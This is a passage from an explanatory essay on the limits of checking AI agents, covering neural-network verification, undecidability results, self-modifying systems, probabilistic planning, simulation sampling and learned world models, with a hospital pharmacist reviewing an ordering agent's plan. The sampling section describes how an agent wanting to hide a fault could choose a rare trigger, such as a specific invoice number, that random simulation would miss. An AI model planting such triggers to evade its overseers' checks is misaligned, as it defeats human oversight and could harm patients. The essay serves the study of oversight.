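Researchers compare these programs in an annual competition. The 2025 competition had eight teams and 25 sets of problems (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). In 2026, eleven teams entered thirteen tools, and the competition had 3,618 problems on 553 networks (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). An AI coding agent wrote most of the second-place tool over two months.

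The networks vary greatly in size. Those that warn aircraft of collisions have five inputs and about 13,000 parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), while one image classifier has 138 million. The problem set for vision transformers uses networks with only 68,000 to 76,000 parameters. Its designers made them shallow and narrow because transformers are hard to verify. These networks classify about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. Widely used language models have billions of parameters.

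The properties are also narrow. A typical problem is to determine whether changing every pixel of a particular image by at most 1/255 of the brightness range could change the label. A few problems are closer to predicting the consequences of actions. One is to determine whether a controller keeps a small drone stable, using a second small network to model how the drone moves. A proof of stability then applies to the real drone only to the extent that this model is accurate.

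Many verifiers reason about exact numbers, whereas real computers round them, so a running network can behave slightly differently from the one in the proof. The competition organizers also usually do not know the right answers in advance. They deduct 150 points for a wrong answer and award 10 for a right one, but they can generally detect a false claim that a property holds only if another tool finds a counterexample.

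### Building systems that must stop

Melo and colleagues, writing in the refereed journal *Scientific Reports*, accept that no program can check every possible AI system. They propose that designers start with a finite set of components proved to have a desired property and combine them only in ways that preserve it, so that every resulting system has the property too. For example, each layer of an ordinary neural network takes a fixed amount of arithmetic, so a network with finitely many layers always stops.

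They also propose a filter. Suppose somebody has written a judge, a program that takes an input and an output and decides whether the output is acceptable. If the judge rejects the AI's output, the system returns a harmless default answer instead, so the combined system never returns an output that the judge rejects. Provided that the AI and the judge both always stop, this works without predicting what the AI will do.

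To ensure that an agent stops, Melo and colleagues suggest either a counter that forces it into a final state after a set number of steps, or a penalty that grows with time until it outweighs any reward for continuing. The counter is much safer, because the penalty works only if the agent actually maximizes the reward its designers wrote down, which is one of the things an overseer would want to check.

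Melo and colleagues go too far in claiming that guaranteed stopping makes a system's other properties decidable. Rice showed that these properties can still be undecidable for programs that always stop but can take infinitely many different inputs. Guaranteeing decidability also requires a finite number of possible inputs, as in Melo and colleagues' own example, where an input of L bits leaves 2<sup>L</sup> cases to check.

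Some properties are also harder to preserve than others when safe components are combined. Two programs that always stop will still stop if one runs after the other. The earlier bound on the sedative in intensive care, 200 − 4 × 40 = 40 vials, is harder to preserve. Either of two changes is safe on its own. Lowering the reorder point from 200 to 170 leaves at least 170 − 160 = 10 vials, and letting another ward share the stock, which raises the maximum use from 40 a day to 48, leaves at least 200 − 192 = 8. If the hospital makes both changes, it could be 22 vials short. Before a designer could combine such changes freely, someone would have to devise a rule that tracks their total effect.

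Melo and colleagues acknowledge that a decidable system isn't necessarily aligned, and that writing the judge is the main practical difficulty. Their judge checks outputs, so it can reject an order for 5,000 vials. It can only reject an order because of how the old supplier will respond if its author has included a model of the supplier.

### Trakhtenbrot's theorem

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, an unrefereed preprint from June, argues that restricting AI systems to finite machines that halt does not solve the problem. He relies on a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950. It concerns finite structures, which are finite collections of objects with relations between them, such as "comes after". The theorem states that no algorithm can list all the sentences of first-order logic (the standard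 logic of "every", "some", "and" and "not") that are true in every finite structure. The proof again uses the halting problem:

1. Take any Turing machine M. Write a sentence describing a complete run of M, with a grid of times and tape squares, the starting position, M's rules, and a moment at which M stops.
2. If M stops, its run fits on a finite grid, so the sentence is true in some finite structure. If M never stops, the sentence is true in none.
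3. The opposite sentence is therefore true in every finite structure exactly when M never stops.
4. Suppose that an algorithm could list all the sentences that are true in every finite structure. Run it alongside M. Either M stops or the opposite sentence eventually appears on the list, so we would have solved the halting problem.

Gumbau Mezquita concludes that nobody can certify a safety property across all possible finite hardware. He concedes that an exhaustive search can decide whether any one fixed, finite system has the property. But he argues that this isn't enough for an AI that rewrites itself, because the guarantee has to cover whatever the AI turns into.

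This step doesn't work for a system on known hardware. An AI confined to a computer with one terabyte of memory can never be in more than 2<sup>8,000,000,000,000</sup> states, however often it rewrites itself. That number is finite, and Trakhtenbrot's theorem requires structures of every size. The theorem becomes relevant if the AI can acquire memory without limit. An overseer can prevent unlimited growth by requiring a new approval for each expansion.

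His better reply to Melo and colleagues is that checking even one finite system can be PSPACE-hard. Problems of this kind are at least as hard as any that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory but no limit on time, and every known method for them takes exponentially long in the worst case. Chess, for example, has a finite number of positions, about 10<sup>44</sup>, so a perfect move always exists, but no computer could search them all. As Gumbau Mezquita notes, the claim of hardness is about the worst case, and some properties of a finite system are easy to check.

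### Systems that modify themselves

Gumbau Mezquita's main result concerns self-modification, which he represents as a rule that takes a program's text and returns the text of the next version. He proves that, for a broad class of such rules, no algorithm can determine for every program whether the next version will have the same safety status. The proof uses Rice's theorem, which applies because keeping the same safety status after the next change is a non-trivial semantic property.

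He then makes the stronger claim that even if we already know the present version is safe, no algorithm can determine whether the next one will be, unless the system has stopped changing what it computes. His own example shows that this does not follow. He counts a program as safe if it returns an output for every input, and his rule changes the program so that it runs forever on every input except 0. The next version is therefore never safe, and an algorithm that always answers "no" is always right. No algorithm can determine in general whether the present version is safe, but the stronger claim assumes that we already know this.

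The claim is true of some other rules. Suppose the rule reads the program's output on input 0 as the description of a second program, and makes the next version run that second program to completion before answering anything. Even if we know that the present version always answers, whether the next one does depends on whether the second program stops. This is the same construction as HaltHarm. The result therefore depends on which modifications the overseer allows.

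A designer can allow only modifications that come with a proof. For example, a hospital might let its ordering software rewrite its forecasting formula every week, as long as a fixed final step, which the software cannot alter, cuts any order above 500 units down to 500. Even if the software computed a different function every week forever, no version would order more than 500 units. A system can therefore have a lasting certificate while it continues to change.

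Gumbau Mezquita partly accepts this, writing that his theorem may not apply if designers restrict a system to a small set of permitted changes, although the system then loses some of its ability to improve itself. He also discusses proof-carrying code, in which the AI must attach a proof of safety that a simple program can check. He objects that the AI could not make safe changes whose proofs are too long, and that checking after each change provides no general guarantee. The first objection is correct, but the second is wrong if the checker is reliable and the proof covers the new version before it runs. The overseer would then reject some safe changes but never approve one that is unsafe by the proof's definition of safety.

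Nobody knows how much useful self-improvement such a rule would prevent. The limit on orders is easy to preserve because it only restricts a single number at the last step. A system that redesigned its own methods of reasoning might be able to prove very few valuable changes safe in any important sense.

Gumbau Mezquita also argues that supervising one AI with another only moves the problem to the supervisor. To understand a general AI, the supervisor must be equally general, so it would need its own supervisor. This holds if the supervisor has to predict everything the AI does, but a supervisor that only checks proofs can be much simpler, as Coq was in the busy beaver case.

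### Agarwal's trilemma

Gumbau Mezquita assumes a verifier that finishes in finite time can examine a system's behavior on only finitely many inputs. A badly behaved system could then behave well on exactly those inputs. This is a serious problem for testing, but anyone who reads the software's final step can see that it never orders more than 500 units, whatever the input. Agarwal makes a similar assumption in her preprint, also unrefereed, which she posted in March 2026 and revised in May.

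Agarwal argues for a trilemma in which no check on an AI system can be sound, complete and fast at once, though a check can have any two of these properties. "Fast" means that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the system's description. She argues separately that a sound and complete check cannot be fast and that a sound and fast check cannot be complete. These two claims are logically equivalent, so she needs only one of the arguments to work.

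The first argument uses the hardness of verifying neural networks and, for Turing-complete systems, Rice's theorem. It is correct for hard properties in the worst case, under the usual assumption that NP-complete problems have no fast solution. It doesn't cover every non-trivial property, although Agarwal claims it does. For example, whether a network labels a particular image a cat is a non-trivial property, but we can check it by running the network once.

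She illustrates the second argument with a simple system that takes a number x between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if x is greater than a threshold θ, and 0 otherwise. She calls it aligned if it outputs 1 on at least 95% of the range, which means that θ is at most 0.05. A system with θ = 0.04 is therefore aligned, and one with θ = 0.06 is not, but they behave differently only when x is between 0.04 and 0.06. A tester who tries 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9 gets the same outputs from both. With no basis for telling them apart, the tester must either approve the misaligned system or refuse the aligned one.

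More generally, n test points always leave a gap at least 1/(n + 1) wide. If the boundary between aligned and misaligned systems is in the middle of that gap, a sound tester has to refuse every system in the aligned half. With 99 tests, that half is at least 0.005 wide.

But a sensible tester would try x = 0.05, where the aligned system outputs 1 and the misaligned one outputs 0, so one test tells them apart. Approving only systems that output 1 there is sound, and it rejects only one aligned system, the one with θ exactly 0.05. Agarwal's bound assumes that somebody places the boundary after the tester has chosen her points, but a real tester knows what standard she is testing for. Even a tester who wanted to find θ itself could choose each point based on earlier answers and halve the uncertainty each time, locating θ to within about 0.001 in ten tests.

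An overseer who can read the threshold θ, the system's only parameter, doesn't need any tests because she can compare it with 0.05 directly. Agarwal's definitions allow this, since they give the verifier the system itself, but the proof treats the verifier as if it could see only outputs. The second argument therefore applies to an overseer who can query a company's model but not inspect it. If she has the weights, the difficulty is working out what they imply, as in the first argument.

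Agarwal's own experiment used a verifier that reads the weights. She trained a network with two inputs and 32 hidden units to output at least 0.5 everywhere in a square region, then calculated bounds as in the example with x and y, without splitting into cases. The method certified boxes covering up to 49% of the square, which contain infinitely many inputs. For the whole square, it could guarantee only that the output was at least 0.0002.

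She presents this as confirmation of the trilemma. But the network was only 95% accurate on a grid of test points, so its output might really fall below 0.5 somewhere, in which case the method was right not to certify it. A complete check would also be easy here. Each hidden unit switches between on and off along a straight line, and 32 lines divide a square into at most 529 regions. The network is linear in each region, so a verifier could settle the question by calculating the output at the regions' corners. With many more inputs and layers, the number of regions can grow exponentially, and an overseer then faces the trade-off the trilemma describes.

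Agarwal recommends that anyone who claims a system is safe state which of the three properties their check lacks and which inputs it covers. This is good advice even where the trilemma doesn't apply. Suppose the agent submits its finished table matching 6,000 old product codes to new ones, and the pharmacist's software compares the active ingredient, strength and form in every pair. The check is sound, complete and fast for this rule and this list, but it does not cover products that the hospital adds next month.

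## How hard is it to calculate a plan's effects?

The pharmacist can check a table of product codes without considering probabilities. She does need them to predict whether a ward will run out of a drug, because deliveries and demand vary from day to day. Even if her world model gives the correct probability of every such event, she still has to combine those probabilities over thirty days to find out how likely a shortage is, and this calculation can be intractable.

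### Plans that involve chance

Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk (1998), in *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning*, worked out how hard it is to evaluate a plan. Their model has states, a starting state, actions, and the probability that each action leads from one state to another. Some states are goals. A plan's value is the probability that it reaches a goal, and evaluating the plan means determining whether this value exceeds a given threshold.

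Their example is building a sand castle. Each dig produces a moat with probability 1/2. Building the castle then succeeds with probability 1/2 if there is a moat and 1/4 if there isn't. If the plan is to dig twice and then build, the probability of having a moat is 3/4, so the plan succeeds with probability 3/4 × 1/2 + 1/4 × 1/4 = 0.4375. In a plan with branches, the builder can stop digging as soon as there is a moat, or after three attempts, and then build. This raises the probability of success to 0.46875 and lowers the average number of digs from 2 to 1.75.

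This method tracks the probability of every possible state after each step. The sand castle has four states, because two yes-or-no facts describe it completely, whether there is a moat and whether there is a castle. But n such facts give 2<sup>n</sup> states, so a model that records only whether each of 60 drugs is in stock has 2<sup>60</sup> states. How hard it is to evaluate a plan therefore depends on whether the model lists every state separately or describes states by facts, as any realistic model of a hospital would.

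| Kind of plan | Model lists every state | Model describes states by facts |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed sequence of steps | PL-complete | PP-complete |
| Branches but no loops | PL-complete | PP-complete |
| Loops | PL-complete | PSPACE-complete |

A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it. Computers can solve PL problems quickly relative to the size of the model, but a model that lists 2<sup>60</sup> states is too long to write down. PP problems ask whether a majority of cases have some property, and are at least as hard as satisfiability. PSPACE problems are at least as hard as PP problems and probably harder.

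The hospital's plan contains a loop because step 5 returns to step 2 if two or more deliveries are wrong. If the agent changed this to "return to step 2 at most three times, then alert the pharmacist", the plan would have only branches, and evaluating it would move from PSPACE to PP.

The proof that even a fixed sequence of steps can be this hard to evaluate uses a plan with only one step:

1. Take any logical formula with n yes-or-no variables.
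2. Define an action that flips a fair coin to set each variable, then checks whether the formula is true.
3. Let the plan consist of performing this action once, and let it succeed if the formula is true.
4. All 2<sup>n</sup> combinations of coin flips are equally likely, so the probability of success is the fraction of combinations that make the formula true.
5. The plan therefore succeeds more than half the time exactly when most combinations make the formula true. Anyone who could evaluate every plan quickly could also solve this majority-counting problem quickly, and it is PP-complete.

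Suppose a plan succeeds when the formula "(x or y) and (z or not x)" is true, all combinations of x, y and z are equally likely, and we want to know whether the plan succeeds more than half the time. The formula is true for four of the eight combinations, so the answer is no. With 60 variables, a single combination out of 2<sup>60</sup> could change the answer, and every known method of finding it takes exponential time in the worst case.

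As with HaltHarm, the plan itself is trivial and all the difficulty comes from one artificial step. The result is about the worst case, like the hardness part of Agarwal's trilemma. A model of medicine deliveries may contain no step that hard. Littman and colleagues mention early experiments in which random majority-counting problems behaved much like random satisfiability problems, which suggests that similar shortcuts might work for both.

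Checking a solution is often much easier than finding it, but this result gives overseers less reason to rely on that. To check a timetable, software only has to confirm that each rule holds. Checking a plan that involves chance can be hard, because it can require counting over an enormous number of cases, though finding a good plan is harder still (Littman and colleagues place it in a class called NP<sup>PP</sup>).

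### Plans without a deadline

Littman and colleagues mostly consider plans of limited size. *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems* (Madani, Hanks and Condon, 2003) considers problems with no limit on plan size and no fixed deadline, in which the agent has only probabilistic information about the current state. It proves that no algorithm can determine, for every such problem, whether there is a plan with a probability of success above a given threshold.

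Nobody can therefore calculate, in general, a length beyond which plans are not worth considering. If somebody could, a computer could answer the question by evaluating every plan up to that length.

This limit applies to searching for a plan, so it doesn't prevent the pharmacist from evaluating the one she has received. It would matter if the plan had a 3% risk of a shortage and she wanted to know, before refusing it, whether any possible plan had a risk below 1%. If the model includes finitely many actions each day, a thirty-day deadline makes this question decidable, because there are only finitely many possible plans, but the question can still be intractable.

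### Judging actions by their consequences

Stenseke (2023), in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, applies results like these to moral theories such as consequentialism, which judges actions by their outcomes. He first imagines an oracle that instantly gives the value of any outcome. Choosing the best of n single actions then takes only n questions. Choosing the best combination takes far more, because two actions that are good separately may be bad together, and their order may matter. Four possible actions give 15 combinations, or 64 if order counts. Twelve actions, the number of steps in the hospital's plan, give 4,095 combinations and about 1.3 billion ordered plans.

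Without the oracle, someone has to work out what causes what. Stenseke considers Bayesian networks, which are diagrams with an arrow from each event to the events that depend on it and a table of probabilities for each event. If the events form a chain, as when a port delay makes a lorry late and the late lorry leaves a shelf empty, a computer can work along it one link at a time, so the time needed grows in proportion to the chain's length. But if many events depend on many others, finding exact probabilities is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as satisfiability.

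Stenseke concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible. This seems right if "perfect" means always finding the best plan, but few overseers need the best plan. The pharmacist doesn't have to compare 1.3 billion plans to decide whether one of them is acceptable. Stenseke notes that Bentham, Mill and Sidgwick, who founded the consequentialist tradition, did not intend their principle as a procedure for making each decision.

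Stenseke also reports a 2020 comparison by Lindner and colleagues of how hard it is to judge a plan under different moral principles. Checking whether each action in a plan is permissible in itself takes time proportional to the plan's length, whereas judging the plan by the total good it does is PSPACE-complete. An overseer can therefore avoid much calculation by replacing some questions about outcomes with rules about steps. However, Stenseke points out that a rule is only this quick to check if the machine can recognise when it applies. For example, "Never cancel an order that a ward relies on" is quick to check only if somebody already knows which orders the wards rely on.

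### What sampling recovers

These hardness results are mainly about exact answers. An overseer who can accept an approximate answer can simulate the plan many times and count how often it fails, which takes much less computation. Littman and colleagues point out that a computer can quickly simulate one action in their models, even when the number of states is enormous, by flipping a weighted coin for each fact in turn without listing the states.

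Hoeffding's inequality gives a number of runs that is enough. If the true probability of failure is p, and a fraction q of n independent runs fail, the probability that q differs from p by ε or more is at most 2e<sup>−2nε²</sup>. For an error of less than one percentage point with 95% confidence, ε is 0.01 and this expression must be at most 0.05. That requires n to be at least ln(40) ÷ 0.0002, which rounds up to 18,445 runs.

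The number of runs needed does not depend on the plan's length, because each run produces a single yes or no however many steps it has. A plan of a thousand steps needs the same number of runs as a plan of twelve, but each run takes longer, and could take a very long time if the process being simulated has no shortcut.

Suppose the pharmacist's simulator takes a tenth of a second to cover the thirty days. The 18,445 runs then take about half an hour. If at least one ward runs out of a drug in 553 of them, she can put the risk at 3%, give or take one percentage point. Halving the margin of error would take four times as many runs. She can use the same runs to estimate other risks, so estimating a hundred different risks, with 95% confidence that all hundred estimates are within one percentage point, takes only 41,471 runs.

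This is consistent with the proof that evaluating plans is PP-complete. The problem is hard because it requires distinguishing a plan that succeeds exactly half the time from one that succeeds in just one more case out of 2<sup>60</sup>. Sampling cannot make that distinction, but the pharmacist does not need it. If her limit were 3% and the estimate also came out at 3%, sampling could still leave her undecided, but she could then run more simulations or treat the plan as too close to the limit.

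Sampling works less well when the overseer wants to account for something she has observed. Suppose a pattern of errors appears in the test deliveries, and the pharmacist wants the risk of a shortage given that pattern. The simplest method is to discard every run without the pattern. If it occurs in one run in a thousand, she needs about 18 million runs to keep 18,445. More sophisticated methods often help, but Stenseke reports that even approximating such probabilities is NP-hard for Bayesian networks in general.

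### Rare disasters

An estimate with an error of one percentage point is useful for a risk of 3% but useless for a risk of one in a million. If a disaster has probability p, the chance that it occurs in none of n runs is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. To exclude a probability of one in a million or more at 95% confidence, this chance must be at most 5%, which takes about three million runs without a disaster. In general, n runs without a disaster exclude probabilities above about 3/n. Even if intensive care never ran out of sedative in the pharmacist's 18,445 runs, they would exclude only a risk above about one in 6,000.

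At a tenth of a second each, three million runs take three and a half days, which is feasible for a hospital. For rarer events, the time required soon becomes impractical. In the coin-flipping construction, the formula might be true for only one of the 2<sup>60</sup> combinations. Ruling this out with 95% confidence would take a computer about 110 years at a billion runs a second. Stenseke describes an algorithm that quickly approximates probabilities in a Bayesian network if none of the network's conditional probabilities are close to zero, but an overseer worried about disasters cannot always assume this.

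An overseer can sometimes use what she knows about a disaster's causes to reduce the number of runs she needs. Suppose an intensive care unit goes without supplies only if the new supplier fails to deliver and the emergency supplier fails in the same week, and that each failure has a one-in-a-thousand chance. Each failure would occur about a hundred times in a hundred thousand runs, enough to estimate both probabilities fairly well. If the failures are independent, multiplying the two probabilities gives one in a million. But a single snowstorm could stop both suppliers, and the true risk might then be hundreds of times higher.

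The figure of three million also depends on the assumption that the simulator produces events as often as they occur in the world. This assumption can be badly wrong if a failure has a specific trigger. Suppose the ordering software cancels all standing orders when it processes one particular ten-digit invoice number. If the simulator picks invoice numbers at random, it would take about 30 billion clean runs to exclude this fault at 95% confidence. But if the real supplier issues invoices in sequence and will reach that number in the second week, the failure is certain. An agent that wanted to hide a fault could choose such a trigger deliberately. Someone who read the code might find the trigger in minutes, so sampling cannot replace the methods of checking programs discussed earlier.

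### Learned models that predict the results of actions

All of this assumes that a simulator exists. Nobody has written one by hand for tasks such as using websites or office software, so researchers train language models to predict an action's effects. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a single model that simulates seven kinds of environment, including computer terminals, phones and websites. An agent can use such a model to compare actions before taking one. In *R-WoM* (2025), the agent proposes several actions, the model simulates a fixed number of steps after each one, and the agent takes the action with the highest estimated reward.

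Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Word to World*, measured how accurate such predictions are. They trained two fairly small language models on tens of thousands of recorded attempts at tasks in text-based environments. They gave a model a real history and an action, and counted how often it predicted the next state exactly. They then had agents attempt whole tasks inside the model, and repeated the same actions in the real environment. The table's consistency ratio is the success rate of these repeated actions divided by the agents' success rate when they worked directly in the real environment. The figures are for one of the two models, and the ratios are averages over seven agents.

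| Environment | Next state predicted exactly | Consistency ratio over whole tasks |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 99.9% | 0.96 |
| SciWorld (science tasks) | 98.6% | 0.91 |
| TextWorld (text adventures) | 70.6% | 0.92 |
| WebShop (a simulated online shop) | 79.1% | 0.67 |

If every error ruined the task and errors were independent, a model that was right on 79% of steps would complete a ten-step task only 9% of the time. The ratio for the shop was 0.67, so many errors there must be harmless. In TextWorld, many apparent errors are just different descriptions of the same state. Still, over whole tasks, the model did worst in the shop, which is the environment most like an open world. It had to generate search results, and real ones are too varied to predict. When Li and colleagues supplied real search results at the start, the ratio for one agent rose from 0.56 to nearly 1. The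 pharmacist could do something similar by giving her model the new supplier's catalogue.

Li and colleagues also tested prediction before an irreversible step. An agent in WebShop cannot undo a purchase, so they had each agent simulate the checkout and buy only if the simulation predicted success. All seven agents did better, but more checking did not always help. GPT-5 completed 51.0% of tasks without checks, 53.8% with up to four checks and 51.5% with up to fifty.

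Predicting further ahead is harder. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of text-based world models, cites a test of physical tasks in which leading models did little better than chance at reasoning several steps forward, while people did very well. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, gave seven models the history of a recorded task and the agent's next action, and asked whether that action, or one a given number of steps later, would break a safety rule. The furthest action they asked about was five steps later in office-type workflows and two steps later in household tasks.

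Several models missed many more of the risky actions beyond the first step, even though their overall accuracy stayed fairly stable. Accuracy can hide these misses because most actions are safe. If five actions in a hundred are risky, a model that never gives a warning is 95% accurate but detects none of them. Other models detected risks at a fairly steady rate across the steps, and in the household tasks some scores dropped and then recovered at later steps.

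These results probably understate how well an overseer could do with a written plan. The models had to predict both what the agent would do next and whether it would be dangerous, whereas the pharmacist can read all twelve steps in advance. Her task would be more like theirs if the plan left many decisions to the agent.

Zhao and colleagues also tested whether such predictions make agents safer. In the workflows, they blocked any action that the model predicted to be too risky and asked the agent for another. Safety scores rose for all four agents, by 3 to 10 points out of 100. But three of the four completed less of their tasks, and the average amount of text used per task rose about sixfold. In the household tasks, the share of tasks completed with confirmed safety rose for only one of four agents.

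An earlier paper, *SafePred* (2026), reported more consistent gains from a similar method, with predictors of several sizes. But a better safety score doesn't prove that the predictions are accurate. When Zhao and colleagues reversed the predictions for one agent, so that the guard blocked actions it should have allowed and vice versa, the safety score rose from 85 to 90, while task completion fell from 82 to 14. The score probably rose because an agent that gets little done has few opportunities to break a rule.

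They also replaced the predictions with actual results, which they got by running each proposed action in a separate copy of the environment. The safety score was 84.7, about the same as with predictions, so correct information about one action was not enough to keep the whole task safe.

### Too few samples or a wrong model

If the pharmacist runs too few simulations, her estimate will differ by chance from the answer her model implies. Running more simulations reduces this error at a known rate. If the model is wrong, running more simulations only brings her estimate closer to the model's wrong answer.

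For example, suppose the new supplier has made 200 deliveries to another hospital and none took more than four days, so the pharmacist's model treats a late delivery as impossible. Three million simulated runs without a late delivery would add no evidence, because the model cannot produce one. The evidence comes from the 200 deliveries, which by the rule of 3/n rule out only late-delivery rates above 1.5%. At that rate, a month with 30 deliveries would have a 36% chance of at least one late delivery.

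Agreement between runs does not reveal this kind of error. *IMPLY* (2026) criticises the common practice of trusting a learned model when its predictions agree with each other. A model that predicts how objects move when pushed might be perfectly consistent even if its predictions don't depend on the object's weight. The paper proposes working out what weight and friction each prediction implies, and checking these against a few real pushes. Two pushes were enough to detect a model whose predictions didn't depend on the object.

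Searching for a good plan makes both kinds of error worse. Suppose an agent compares 1,000 plans that all have a true risk of 3%, with 18,445 runs for each. The best-looking plan will appear, by luck, to have a risk of about 2.6%. The pharmacist can correct this by running the chosen plan again with new random numbers. But *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) warns that a search can also favour actions whose results the model predicts too optimistically. If the model omits late deliveries, the search will tend to choose plans that keep very little stock, and new runs of the same model will make those plans look just as safe. Only evidence from outside the model can correct this, and a small test provides little. If all ten test orders in step 4 arrived on time, that would rule out only late-delivery rates above about 26%.

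## Is running a plan the only way to learn what it does?

The pharmacist's simulator works through thirty days of deliveries step by step in each of her 18,445 runs. A formula that gave the stock on day 30 directly would save nearly all of that work. The physicist Stephen Wolfram argues in *Will AIs Take All Our Jobs and End Human History—or Not?* (2023) that many processes are computationally irreducible, meaning that they have no such formula and can only be predicted by, in effect, repeating the whole computation.

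### Two simple rules

Wolfram's standard examples are cellular automata. The simplest kind is a row of cells, each containing 0 or 1. At every step, all the cells update at once, following a rule that determines each cell's new value only from its old value and those of its two neighbours. There are 256 such rules, which Wolfram numbered from 0 to 255.

*A Concrete View of Rule 110 Computation* (Cook, 2009) describes Rule 110 as changing a 0 to a 1 if the cell to its right is 1, and a 1 to a 0 if both its neighbours are 1. Under Rule 90, a cell becomes 1 if exactly one of its neighbours is 1, and otherwise becomes 0. Here, both rules start from a single 1 with 0s on either side.

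| Step | Rule 110 | Rule 90 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | `000001` | `00000100000` |
| 1 | `000011` | `00001010000` |
| 2 | `000111` | `00010001000` |
| 3 | `001101` | `00101010100` |
| 4 | `011111` | `01000000010` |
| 5 | `110001` | `10100000101` |

Rule 90 can be predicted without running every step. After 4 steps, a cell is 1 if exactly one of the cells 4 places to its left and right started as 1. The same holds for 8 steps and 8 places, and for every other power of two. One million is the sum of seven powers of two, so a cell's value after a million steps depends on only 2<sup>7</sup> = 128 starting cells, and it is 1 if an odd number of them were 1. Computing it step by step would take a trillion updates.

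Nobody knows a comparable shortcut for Rule 110. Cook had shown earlier that Rule 110 can imitate any Turing machine from a suitable starting row, so some questions with no time limit, such as whether a given pattern will ever appear, are undecidable. Irreducibility concerns questions with a time limit, such as what a particular cell will contain after a million steps. These can always be answered by running the rule, and the only issue is whether there is a quicker way.

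### Wolfram's claim about AI

Wolfram derives irreducibility from his Principle of Computational Equivalence, which holds that almost all processes whose behavior is not obviously simple perform equally sophisticated computations. If so, a brain or computer that tries to predict such a process is no more sophisticated than the process, and generally cannot reach the outcome in fewer steps. In *A New Kind of Science: A 15-Year View*, Wolfram concedes that the principle "might not be true".

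Even if it is true, the conclusion does not follow for every case. Rule 110 can imitate any computer, but if it starts with a row of 0s, the row never changes, and no one needs to run it to know this.

Wolfram's 2023 essay applies the idea to an AI that must "never do anything bad". He argues that no set of rules can guarantee this if the behavior of the AI or its surroundings is irreducible, and that the only systematic way to avoid surprises is to build an AI that does not use the full power of computation. He considers the computation too shallow to be irreducible when data passes through a neural network only once. An agent that feeds its output back in and runs its own programs does not have this limit.

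Wolfram's July 2026 essay *Towards a Theory of Bugs* examines small Turing machines that seem to add 1 to any number. One of them is right for every number up to 62, but for 63 it gives 72. Wolfram attributes such surprises to irreducibility, which he thinks can always appear unexpectedly in a trained neural network too. He also argues that if people could completely foresee a program's behavior, it would not be worth running, because they could write down the answer themselves.

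This last argument doesn't distinguish a program's output from its properties. Suppose we have a proof that a program multiplies any two numbers correctly. We can be certain that it will return the right product of two 400-digit numbers and still need to run it to find out what the product is. Similarly, Wolfram proves in his essay that a particular machine correctly adds 1 to every number.

He accepts that people can work out some features of an irreducible system without running the whole process, and says every such system has infinitely many of these "pockets of computational reducibility". But he objects that the property somebody cares about may not be one of them. This is reasonable, and whether it matters to an overseer depends on which properties she needs to predict and whether the designer has made them easy to predict.

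### How hard is Rule 110 to predict?

It is hard to test whether a process is irreducible in Wolfram's sense. Israeli and Goldenfeld (2006), in *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, point out that the definition is loose, because it is not always clear how to compare running times on different kinds of computer. Wolfram also allows that irreducible systems may have "superficial" shortcuts, but does not say exactly which ones count as superficial.

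Turlough Neary and Damien Woods proved in 2006 that predicting Rule 110 is P-complete. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Predicting one cell of Rule 110 after n steps is in P because it takes about n² updates.

Many processors working together can reduce the time. With enough of them, all the cells in a row can change at once, so a million steps take a million rounds instead of a million million updates done one at a time. For Rule 90, processors could combine the 128 starting cells in pairs, then keep pairing the results, and finish in seven rounds. A problem is called efficiently parallel if a reasonable number of processors can solve it in a number of rounds that grows no faster than a power of the logarithm of its size. For a million steps, that might mean a few hundred rounds.

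Predicting Rule 110 is P-complete, which means that every problem in P can be translated into a prediction about Rule 110. An efficient parallel method for Rule 110 would therefore give us one for every problem in P. Most computer scientists doubt that this is possible, but nobody has proved it impossible. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) relies on this conjecture when it explains P-complete as "not efficiently parallelizable".

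The proof depended on how quickly Rule 110 can simulate a Turing machine. Cook reports that researchers originally assumed the simulation took exponential time. If it did, a short calculation could turn into a very long run of Rule 110, and a shortcut for Rule 110 might save no time on the original calculation. Neary and Woods showed that polynomial time is enough.

Their result is weaker than Wolfram's claim because it concerns only the worst case, so some starting rows may be easy, and because it doesn't rule out smaller savings. Israeli and Goldenfeld describe one such saving, in which a computer looks up the future of whole blocks of cells in a table. Many patterns can never appear after the first few steps, so a table for blocks of 21 cells needs only about 3% of the possible entries. This method reduces the work only by a constant factor, but that can determine whether an overseer gets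 her answer before a deadline.

### Running a copy first

Irreducibility sets a minimum number of steps for a prediction, but a simulation can run those steps much faster than they happen in the world. The pharmacist's simulator covers thirty days in a tenth of a second, about 26 million times faster than the events, so she gets her forecast in time without any shortcut.

Such simulations are also becoming cheaper. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report mostly by Google DeepMind researchers, estimates that the computing power a dollar buys has multiplied by about 1.5 each year for six decades. If that continued, a simulation that costs $1,000 today would cost about $17 in ten years, provided it could use the added power. Much of the recent growth has come from using more processors, which helps the pharmacist because her runs are independent, but helps less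 with one long chain of steps. The report also cautions that even an AI far beyond human level would not be omnipotent. Greater intelligence would not, for example, reduce the number of steps needed to predict an irreducible process, although faster hardware would still reduce the time.

An overseer loses this head start if the plan consists mostly of computation. Suppose the agent wants to spend ten days working out a new stock policy on the hospital's fastest computers and then apply it. No simulation could finish much sooner. But the overseer can let the agent do the calculation on an isolated copy of the data, then review the policy before deciding whether the hospital should use it. She has to wait ten days, but the wards are not at risk in the meantime if the isolation works.

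This method fails when a calculation needs replies from outside. The overseer can run a copy of the ordering software in isolation, but she can't copy the new supplier's staff, so she needs a model of how they will respond. Her difficulty is then mainly that she doesn't know enough about them. Irreducibility can make it necessary to run a plan's calculations to learn the result, but not to carry out the plan itself.

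### Predicting less detail

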